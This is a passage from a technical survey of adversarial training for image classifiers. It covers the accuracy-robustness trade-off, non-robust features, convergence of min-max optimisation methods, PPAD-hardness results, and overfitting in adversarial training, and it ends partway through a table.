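For the first 75 of 120 epochs, the two copies train independently. After that, both are periodically reset to θ_g so that they don't drift too far apart for their average to work. Only θ_g is kept at the end, so the final model is no larger than usual. The extra copy needs memory, but training on clean images takes little computation compared with the inner search.

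On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with the method reached 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.32% and 44.37% for PGD training in the same paper. For a WRN-32-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.32% to 91.03% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.11% to 52.91%. The paper's theorem on expected error assumes convex losses, which deep networks do not have, so the evidence for the method comes from these experiments.

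The gain in clean accuracy looks solid, but the gain in robustness may be partly due to a weak baseline. In *Robust Alignment*, plain PGD training gives the 18-layer network 46.74% under AutoAttack, slightly more than the averaged weights achieve. It gives a WRN-28-10 50.96%, almost five points more than the baseline for the slightly deeper WRN-32-10. The training settings differ, and *Robust Alignment* reports the best checkpoint of each run, which can make a large difference. Against that stronger baseline, weight averaging improves the 18-layer network's clean accuracy by about six points and barely changes its robustness. On ImageNet, where the baseline is standard adversarial training of a 50-layer network, the gains shrink to 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

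No figures are available for either method when training with tens of millions of synthetic images, as the best models now do. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that gains found on CIFAR-10 alone can shrink with that much extra data. Their own alignment term added 4.6 points of clean accuracy without synthetic images, 1.2 points with one million and 0.7 points with 20 million. They also list a modified KL loss that improved both clean and robust accuracy without synthetic images. With 20 million, it still raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

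## A data distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

Better methods and more images have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard CIFAR-10 models, but have not closed it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that part of this gap may be unavoidable whatever the training method. They built an artificial classification task, simple enough to analyse completely, in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

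### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features equals ηy plus its own normally distributed noise with variance 1, where η is a small number.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. A classifier that uses a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, because a shift of 0.03 is small compared with the noise. But the noise is independent across features, so averaging all 10,000 reduces its standard deviation to 0.01 and leaves the shift at 0.03. The average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. To do better than 95%, a classifier has to use the weak features, because nothing else indicates when x₁ is wrong.

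Suppose an adversary can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. This is far too little to change the sign of x₁, but subtracting 0.06y from every weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would under the opposite label, and the sign of their average matches y only 0.1% of the time.

### The theorem and its proof

Tsipras and colleagues prove the following for any ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η, where δ stands for an error rate and not a perturbation:

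if clean accuracy ≥ 1 − δ, then robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ achieves it.

The proof compares attacked inputs with clean inputs of the other class. Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where x₁ agrees with the label, and B its error rate where x₁ disagrees. Then

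clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

Suppose the adversary attacks an input where x₁ agrees with the label. The weak features now point to the opposite class, so the attacked input looks just like a clean input of that class whose x₁ happens to be wrong. The classifier cannot tell the two apart. It is right on the attacked input as often as it would be wrong on the clean one, which is B. In the same way, it is right with probability A on attacked inputs where x₁ disagrees with the label. Against this attack,

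robust accuracy = pB + (1 − p)A

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p). Since p ≥ 1/2, this is at least pB + (1 − p)A, which proves the bound.

The proof holds for any type of classifier and any amount of training data, so the trade-off is inherent to this distribution. Tsipras and colleagues show that, with slightly larger η, ordinary training of a linear classifier (a support vector machine) gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training puts all the weight on x₁ and gets 95% on both. A weak feature with weight w adds ηw to the average margin, but the attack can subtract εw, so using the feature reduces the average margin under attack whenever ε exceeds η.

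"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports a similar threshold in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier used even pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation with the label was below a certain level.

### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after the adversary changes each image to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust.

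To test whether such features help to classify real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that looked wrong. They first trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training image. They then used PGD to alter each image slightly so that the network assigned it to its target class, and relabelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a cat to a person might now be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

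One version used random target classes, so an image's visible content was almost unrelated to its new label. The other always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled a deer. A network that learned from visible content would then classify every test cat as a deer and get almost every test image wrong. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals.

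| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. A little information about visible content can leak into the random version, but in the next-class version, relying on visible content leads a model to the wrong answer. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore good evidence that the tiny alterations contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class.

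Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They built new training images that reproduced a robust network's internal features but were otherwise unrelated to the originals. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 0.0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave 90.8% clean accuracy and 70.9% robust accuracy, so changing the data recovered only part of the robustness.

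More recent work has found non-robust features in other domains, including biomedical images (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026). *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop these features. But non-robust features don't account for every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

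These experiments show that photographs contain features like the weak ones in the artificial task, and that ordinary networks use them. But the theorem also needs the robust features to be insufficient on their own, as x₁ is when p is below 1. Nobody has measured how accurate the best robust features of photographs could be. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some very similar tasks a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds it, but ordinary training does not.

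### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that such a classifier exists for standard image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image, both well above the usual perturbation of 0.031. They also found distances larger than the usual perturbation in the other three datasets, after setting aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

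Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible example. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's prediction doesn't change. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation smaller than r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification is not intrinsic.

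The proof requires a gap between classes across all the images that could occur, while the measurements cover only those in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect close pairs to be rare. In high dimensions, however, a sample can pass the separation test even when the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. If we drew 50,000 examples from the artificial distribution with the numbers above, the closest pair from different classes would be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, about 70 times the adversary's 0.06. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any feature, and with 10,000 noisy features some difference is always large.

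The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues provides direct evidence from photographs too. Changes of at most 8/255 turned about 3% of the CIFAR-10 test images into recognisable objects of the wrong class, so the true classes come much closer together than the images in the dataset do.

Yang and colleagues' training results are more informative than the distances, and suggest that much of the difficulty lies in generalising from the training images. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the corresponding test images. Its clean accuracy fell by 16.3 points between training and test images, compared with 6.2 points for an ordinary network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, improved both clean and robust accuracy for TRADES.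 At β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%.

### The finite-data explanation

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a case where robustness is possible but needs more examples. Each input is yθ plus normal noise, where y is the label (±1) and θ is an unknown vector of d entries, each with a typical size of 1. At a suitable noise level, one labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error. Robustness to perturbations of a fixed size ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples, and no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

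With enough examples, averaging the inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier with at most 1% robust error. The conflict disappears because the adversary here can move a feature by at most a quarter of its typical class signal. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the adversary can move each weak feature by twice its signal, which is enough to reverse that signal.

Schmidt and colleagues also study features that are always +1 or −1. Rounding each perturbed value to the nearer of the two undoes the attack, so robustness needs no additional training examples. This fits the small loss of accuracy from robust training on MNIST, where most pixels are almost fully black or white.

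The need for more data explains low robust accuracy, but not why adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues address this with an example where adding correctly labelled data increases clean error. The true output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, without noise. The learner has one training point, (0, 0, 1), and chooses the shortest weight vector that fits it. It learns θ₃ correctly and sets the other two weights to zero.

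Suppose the true values are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, and we add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The shortest weight vector that fits both points has 1/2 as each of its first two weights. The extra point therefore reduces the error in the first weight from 1 to 1/2 but raises the error in the second from 0 to 1/2. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated in the test data, the expected squared error rises whenever the mean square of x₂ is more than three times that of x₁. With mean squares of 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, for example, it rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75.

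The added point is correctly labelled, but it makes the learner guess wrongly about a direction the data do not cover. Points covering every direction would remove the error. Raghunathan and colleagues show the same effect with small perturbations when the true function is a staircase. With only a few points, a learner fits a straight line that is nearly correct. If the fit must also be flat around each point, it follows the steps there but strays badly from the true function elsewhere.

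Their remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinary model to label additional images and then trains adversarially on the original and additional images together. For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that this never increases the clean error over that of the ordinary model. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training method | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
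|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The ordinary network was also trained on the additional images, so this is the kind of comparison missing for the leaderboard's best models. The gap in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points. Limited data therefore explains a substantial part of the original loss, and perhaps all of it, but half a million images did not eliminate the gap.

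*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) also shows that additional unlabelled images can improve robustness, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested for TRADES. It supports this with theory and with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Limited capacity and perturbations that change the class

A model may also be too simple to represent a rule that is both accurate and robust, as the linear classifier in the first section was for points A and B. This is unlikely to be the main cause for large networks. Yang and colleagues' network had enough capacity to classify nearly all clean training images and most attacked ones correctly. It may still have been unable to represent a rule that works equally well on new images, and larger networks do improve both clean and robust accuracy somewhat.

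The adversary may also change the correct answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) makes this objection to the artificial task, where an attacked input may be more likely to belong to the opposite class. With the numbers above, the weak features of an attacked input typically favour the wrong label by odds of more than 60 million to one, while x₁ favours one label or the other by only 19 to one. Someone who knew the distribution but not about the attack would therefore choose the wrong label too.

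For photographs, the strength of this objection depends on what makes a label correct. If human judgement determines the label, a slightly altered cat is usually still a cat, however strongly its non-robust features indicate a deer. The robust and non-robust features then do conflict, and a robust classifier has to give up useful information. But if people also see the altered image as a deer, the perturbation set is too large.

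The effect of worst-case training on clean accuracy depends on the perturbation set. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, using the worst of ten random transformations each time. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 94.6% to 95.0%, so training on worst cases does not in itself reduce clean accuracy.

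### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train ordinary and robust versions of the same network on more and more new labelled images and measure the gap in clean accuracy between them. If limited data causes the gap, it should shrink to zero. If the gap levels off and a larger network closes it, the cause is limited capacity. If the remaining errors are mostly on images that an attack can alter enough for people to see a different class, the cause is the perturbation set. A gap that none of these causes explains would be inherent in the sense of Tsipras and colleagues.

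Testing a few dataset sizes would not show whether more data eventually closes the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small samples of MNIST but reduced it on larger ones, while Raghunathan and colleagues found that more labelled CIFAR-10 images narrowed the gap. These results could both fit a pattern that Chen, Min and colleagues identify in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), which proves for simple data models that the gap can grow before it starts to shrink. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that the gap eventually closes against a weak adversary but persists, even with infinite data, against one strong enough to change the true label.

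Theory published in 2026 has not settled whether accuracy and robustness conflict for photographs, but it clarifies when they can. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn a classification task from examples in their input. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount for some mixtures and leaves it unchanged for others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) suggests that both situations can occur within one dataset. In its model, hard examples have a class signal weaker than the perturbation, and training on more of them raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes an earlier proof that,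 as the perturbation size ε approaches zero, the adversarially trained classifier approaches one with the lowest possible clean error.

Human performance puts a limit on how much accuracy a classifier would inherently have to lose to become robust. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that people are both accurate and robust classifiers, since the perturbations are meant to be imperceptible. Tsipras and colleagues had qualified this common view in 2018, noting that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If both are right, more data and better training could bring a robust network up to human accuracy, and any unavoidable loss would be limited to the accuracy that ordinary networks achieve beyond that.

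## Small games in which alternating updates do not converge

Even if an accurate robust classifier exists, adversarial training still has to find it. Danskin's theorem covers only single steps. Optimisation theorists study where many steps lead by using games in which one player adjusts x to lower a function f(x, y) while the other adjusts y to raise it. The main kinds of failure can occur even when x and y are single numbers.

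### Three methods on the game f(x, y) = xy

Suppose one player chooses x to make xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is (0, 0), the only point where neither player can gain by moving alone.

The derivative of xy is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y. Gradient descent-ascent with step size s moves both players at once, x downhill and y uphill:

x′ = x − sy, y′ = y + sx

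When we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + s²). With s = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, and after 100 steps the players are 1.64 times as far away as at the start. Each step is at right angles to the line from the solution to the players' current position, so it ends slightly outside the circle they were on. This happens at any step size, so a smaller step only slows the outward spiral.

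Now let the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x:

x′ = x − sy, y′ = y + sx′ = sx + (1 − s²)y

The matrix of this update has rows (1, −s) and (s, 1 − s²), and its determinant is (1 − s²) + s² = 1. The update therefore preserves areas. That alone would not keep the players within bounds, because a map can preserve area while stretching in one direction and squeezing in another. But the two diagonal entries add up to 2 − s², which lies between −2 and 2 for any step size between 0 and 2. The eigenvalues are then a complex-conjugate pair with product 1, so both have absolute value 1 and the players go round an ellipse. Its equation is

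x² − sxy + y² = constant

Substituting x′ and y′ confirms that the left side does not change. Starting from (1, 0) with s = 0.1, the players complete a circuit in about 63 steps. Their distance from the solution stays between 0.976 and 1.026 and does not shrink on average.

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) illustrates the difference with a cat-shaped set of starting points. After 24 simultaneous steps of size 0.2, the cat covers about 2.6 times its original area, while alternating steps distort it but leave its area unchanged. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends the result to games of the form xᵀBy, where x and y are vectors and B is a matrix. Simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, but alternating updates stay bounded if the step size is below a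 limit that depends on B.

The extragradient method does converge. Each player first takes a trial step, then goes back and takes the real step using the gradient measured at the trial point:

x̂ = x − sy, ŷ = y + sx

x′ = x − sŷ = (1 − s²)x − sy

y′ = y + sx̂ = (1 − s²)y + sx

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − s²)² + s² = 1 − s² + s⁴, which is less than 1 for any step size s below 1. With s = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901, and after 100 steps the distance is 0.61 of its original value. The gradient at the trial point is turned slightly inwards, enough to outweigh the outward drift.

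The same three behaviours occur in machine learning. In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a very simple generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fake data and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The generator could only shift random noise by a fixed amount, the discriminator was a logistic classifier, and the real data were the CIFAR-10 training images. From the same starting point and with the same step size, simultaneous updates spiralled outwards, alternating updates settled into a cycle, and the extragradient method approached the stationary point.

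### Convergence guarantees by type of function

The xy game is convex-concave, which is the easiest class of min-max problem. A convex-concave function curves upwards or is straight in x for every fixed y, and curves downwards or is straight in y for every fixed x. If both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets, a solution always exists and several methods find it efficiently, so the spiral in the xy game is caused by the update method rather than the problem.

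Plain gradient descent-ascent can solve convex-concave games if its step size shrinks over time and the players use the average of their past positions. In the xy game, alternating updates circle the solution, but the average of their positions over T steps approaches it at a rate of 1/T. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves an O(1/T) rate for some games in which each player chooses a list of probabilities. These proofs rely on convexity, so they don't apply to averaging the weights of a deep network.

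Adding curvature is another remedy. If we add (α/2)x² − (α/2)y² to xy, each player is penalised for moving away from zero, and a simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − αs)² + s². With s = 0.1, this factor falls below 1 once α is just over 0.05. In Grimmer and colleagues' small network, increasing the penalty first turned the outward spiral into a cycle, which then shrank to a point at some α between 0.4 and 0.6.

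In the next class, nonconvex-concave problems, f can be nonconvex in x, as a network's loss is in its weights, but must be concave in y. The natural goal is then to minimise the worst-case loss, Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y). Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) prove in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that gradient descent-ascent finds an approximate stationary point of Φ if the step size for x is much smaller than the one for y. Because x changes slowly, y can get close to maximising f for the current x, and a step in x is then nearly a gradient step on Φ.

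A stationary point here is one where the slope of Φ, or of a smoothed version if Φ has kinks, is at most ε. The number of gradient evaluations needed to find one grows no faster than 1/ε⁶, or 1/ε² if f is strongly concave in y (its curvature in y never falls below some fixed positive amount). The point may still be far from the global minimum of Φ, which is NP-hard to find in general.

Lin and colleagues give the example of the xy game with y restricted to the range from −1 to 1, for which Φ(x) = |x|. Let s_x and s_y be the step sizes. While y is inside its range, a step hardly changes x²/s_x + y²/s_y. Since y cannot leave that range, x ends up swinging between about −√(s_x/s_y) and √(s_x/s_y). With equal step sizes, x swings between about −1 and 1. If the step size for x is a hundred times smaller than the one for y, the updates still cycle, but x stays within about 0.1 of the minimum of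 Φ.

Neither assumption holds in the nonconvex-nonconcave class, which includes training deep networks against perturbations. The players may converge, cycle or diverge, depending on the function, the method and the starting point. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples on a square. In one, gradient descent-ascent and the extragradient method both end in the same cycle from every starting point except the solution. In the other, both converge if they start near the solution and move to the boundary if they start far from it.

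*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies games in which each player's parameters pass through a nonlinear function before entering a simple game such as xy. With infinitely small steps and suitable starting points, the parameters keep cycling and do not converge.

Ordinary minimisation avoids such cycles because every sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss, so the path can never return to an earlier point. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, identify this as the key difference between minimisation and min-max problems. Suppose the players in the xy game start at (1, 1), where the value is 1. The x player moves to −1, which lowers the value to −1. The y player then moves to −1, which raises it to 1. The x player returns to 1, which lowers it to −1 again, and the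 y player returns to 1, which raises it back to 1. Each move helped the player who made it, but after four moves they are back at (1, 1).

### A repair and the condition it needs

Extragradient methods can be made to work on some nonconvex-nonconcave problems. To see when, write z for the pair (x, y), and let F(z) contain the derivative of f with respect to x and minus the derivative with respect to y. Gradient descent-ascent is then z′ = z − sF(z). Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, assume that some solution z* satisfies the weak Minty condition:

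F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ ρ‖F(z)‖² for every z

If ρ is zero, the step −F(z) never points away from the solution z*. The xy game meets this condition with equality, since F(z)·z = yx − xy = 0. A negative ρ allows the step to point somewhat away from the solution. Pethick and colleagues prove convergence for any ρ above −1/(2L), where L bounds how fast F changes.

Their method takes a long trial step of size γ and then a shorter real step of size a:

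ẑ = z − γF(z), z′ = z − aF(ẑ)

Without constraints on the players, the main argument is short. To get closer to z*, the real step has to point towards it, so F(ẑ)·(z − z*) must be positive. Since z = ẑ + γF(z), this product equals

F(ẑ)·(ẑ − z*) + γF(ẑ)·F(z)

By the weak Minty condition, the first term is at least ρ‖F(ẑ)‖². For the second, if γ ≤ 1/L, then ‖F(ẑ) − F(z)‖ ≤ ‖F(z)‖, and squaring both sides and expanding gives F(ẑ)·F(z) ≥ ½‖F(ẑ)‖². The whole expression is therefore at least (ρ + γ/2)‖F(ẑ)‖², which is positive if γ > −2ρ. Any real step with a < γ + 2ρ then brings the players closer to z*. A suitable γ has to lie between −2ρ and 1/L, so one exists only if ρ > −1/(2L).

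The trial step must therefore be long enough to compensate for a misleading gradient but short enough that the gradient at the point it reaches is still relevant. On Forsaken, a two-dimensional test problem, an earlier version of the method with fixed step sizes ends in a cycle. Pethick and colleagues' adaptive version takes longer trial steps where the local curvature allows them, and converges.

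The weak Minty condition is hard to check for a real training problem because it involves an unknown solution and every possible z. *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the condition with a method that pulls each player towards a running average of that player's own past positions. The method converged on Forsaken and three other problems notorious for cycles. The proof still needs an assumption about one of the players, such as that f is concave in y or that its slope is steep wherever f is well below its maximum.

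The method in *STay-ON-the-Ridge* makes much weaker assumptions but needs second derivatives. It starts at a corner of the box of allowed values and works through the players' conditions one coordinate at a time, following a path that keeps the conditions for earlier coordinates satisfied. The proof shows that this path cannot close on itself and must end at a solution, even though no quantity decreases steadily along it. It does not show that the path reaches the solution quickly.

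### Why no fast general method is likely

Some games have no point at which neither player can gain by moving, so a general method cannot aim for one. In the game f(x, y) = (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1, the x player lowers f by matching y and the y player raises f by moving away from x, so one of them can always improve. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis therefore define an approximate local min-max point, at which neither player can gain as much as ε by moving δ or less. In this game, (0.5, 0.5) is such a point for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, because f is already at its minimum for x and moving y by 0.05 raises it by only 0.0025.

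If f is smooth and δ is small enough relative to ε, such a point always exists. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from a box to itself has a fixed point, which the map leaves unchanged. A step of gradient descent-ascent followed by projection back into the box is such a map, and its fixed points are local min-max points. But the theorem doesn't give a fast way to find one.

The complexity class PPAD describes such search problems. It is defined by a problem on a graph of 2ⁿ nodes, where each node has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Short programs compute the next and previous node. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. One must exist because the line is finite, but following the arrows could take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains every search problem that can be translated efficiently into this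 one. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class, including for finding Brouwer fixed points and Nash equilibria. Most researchers doubt that such algorithms exist, though nobody has proved that they don't.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding approximate local min-max points is PPAD-hard when the constraints are joint, meaning that the values open to one player depend on the other's choice. The constraints in adversarial training are not joint, because the adversary may change each pixel by up to 8/255 whatever the model's weights are. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, show how such a proof relies on the joint constraint. Let G be a vector-valued function that defines an instance of a PPAD-hard problem, and let f(x, y) =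 (x − y)·G(x). If the constraint keeps x and y close together, both players' gradients nearly equal G(x), up to sign, and any solution of the game also solves the hard problem.

In February 2026, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, by Bernasconi and Castiglioni, showed that finding a local min-max point remains PPAD-hard when each player has an independent box to choose from. This had been unclear for several years. With independent boxes, it is difficult to force the players together because their goals are opposed, so if one gains by imitating the other, the other gains by moving away. The proof builds two PPAD-hard problems into one game and uses the distances between matching parts of x and y to represent the signals in a logical circuit. If all the signals are consistent, they solve a hard problem about the circuit. If one is wrong, some part of x must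 be close to its counterpart in y, and that part solves the other hard problem.

Three further results from 2026 leave even less room for a fast general method:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, consider algorithms that learn about f only by requesting its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case the number of requests grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if the required accuracy is moderate. This bound does not depend on any unproved belief about PPAD.
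- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, show that PPAD-hardness does not need complicated functions. It already holds for quadratic polynomials in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. Unlike xy, these polynomials must include products of one player's own variables, such as x₁x₂, because otherwise the game would be convex-concave.
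- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, return to one number per player. They prove hardness for CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD whose problems also have a quantity that improves along the way. Any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε requests for values and gradients.

The two-dimensional result concerns high precision. Checking every point of a fine grid takes requests roughly in proportion to 1/ε². This is feasible for moderate accuracy, but each extra decimal place roughly triples even the lower bound. An efficient method would need only modest extra work per digit.

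For comparison, finding an approximate local minimum of a smooth nonconvex function takes a number of gradient steps proportional to 1/ε, regardless of the number of variables. The difficulty therefore comes from the opposition between the players, not from nonconvexity alone.

These theorems show that every algorithm is slow on some functions, which the proofs construct to encode circuits or hidden lines. They do not show that training a particular network is hard, and the loss of an image classifier on photographs may have a much more helpful structure. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains networks to very low loss. Assuming that PPAD has no fast algorithms, the hardness results rule out a fast method with a convergence guarantee for all smooth min-max problems. Any efficient guarantee for adversarial training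 therefore has to use something specific about networks, data or perturbations.

### How far the theory applies to adversarial training

Adversarial training also differs from these games in the order of moves. A local min-max point is defined as if the players choose simultaneously, whereas the adversary in the min-max problem sees the model before choosing a perturbation. With this order, a solution exists whenever f is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded. In the game (x − y)², the x player should choose 0.5, which limits the loss to 0.25, reached at y = 0 or y = 1. Any other x allows a larger loss.

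The inner search is also much closer to a full reply than the single ascent step of gradient descent-ascent. In gradient descent-ascent, y starts each round from its previous position and lags behind x, which causes the cycles. PGD instead starts afresh for each example and takes several steps. In the xy game with y between −1 and 1, ten signed steps of 0.25 carry y from any starting point to whichever end of its range is worst for x. x then moves steadily towards zero and ends up moving back and forth within one step of it. That keeps x within 0.1 of the solution when its step size is 0.1, whereas equal-step gradient descent-ascent leaves it swinging between −1 and 1. Shrinking x's step size over time would remove the remaining movement.

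Lin and colleagues describe such nested methods as inexact gradient descent on the worst-case loss Φ. They point out that Φ is the right quantity to study because practitioners want a robust classifier and have no use for the final perturbations. However, they list adversarial training as an example of a nonconvex-concave problem, and it does not fit that description. Even for a linear classifier, the logistic loss is convex in the perturbation, and a deep network's loss has many separate maxima.

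The mismatch may matter less than it seems, because these proofs use concavity to ensure that the adversary can get close to the best reply. FGSM does this for a linear classifier without any concavity. For deep networks, the only evidence that the adversary gets close is that Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs ended at similar losses. If PGD comes close to the worst perturbation, and ties between perturbations cause no trouble, adversarial training should behave much like ordinary minimisation of a rugged loss. If the search is too weak, that comparison no longer holds, and real training runs can lose robustness they had gained.

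The defender's small steps also matter. The xy game cycled around its corners in four moves because both players jumped straight to their best replies, and Balcan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can fail to converge for the same reason. In adversarial training, the adversary comes close to its best reply while the defender takes a small step. This resembles gradient descent-ascent more closely when the attacker is itself a model that keeps its weights between rounds, as when two language models train against each other.

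## Training runs that gain robustness and then lose it

On CIFAR-10, a network can gain robustness from adversarial training and then lose it if training continues. In catastrophic overfitting, which mostly affects training with a single-step search, robustness to PGD falls to almost nothing within an epoch. In robust overfitting, which affects PGD training too, robust accuracy on test images declines over many epochs while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Clean accuracy usually stays level or improves, so anyone tracking only that would miss both failures.

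### One gradient step from a random start

Seven-step PGD needs eight gradient computations per update and FGSM needs only two, but the network that Mądry's group trained against FGSM had no robustness to PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that starting the FGSM search at a random point of the perturbation set, instead of at the image, can prevent this. The search then takes one signed step and clips the result back into the set.

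The idea came from "free" adversarial training, which uses a single gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation, and carries each perturbation over to the next batch. A perturbation left over from other images is unlikely to be a good place to start. Wong and colleagues therefore guessed that the method works simply because the search starts somewhere other than the image. They trained an 18-layer network with several versions of the search and tested it with 50-step PGD:

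| Inner search in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
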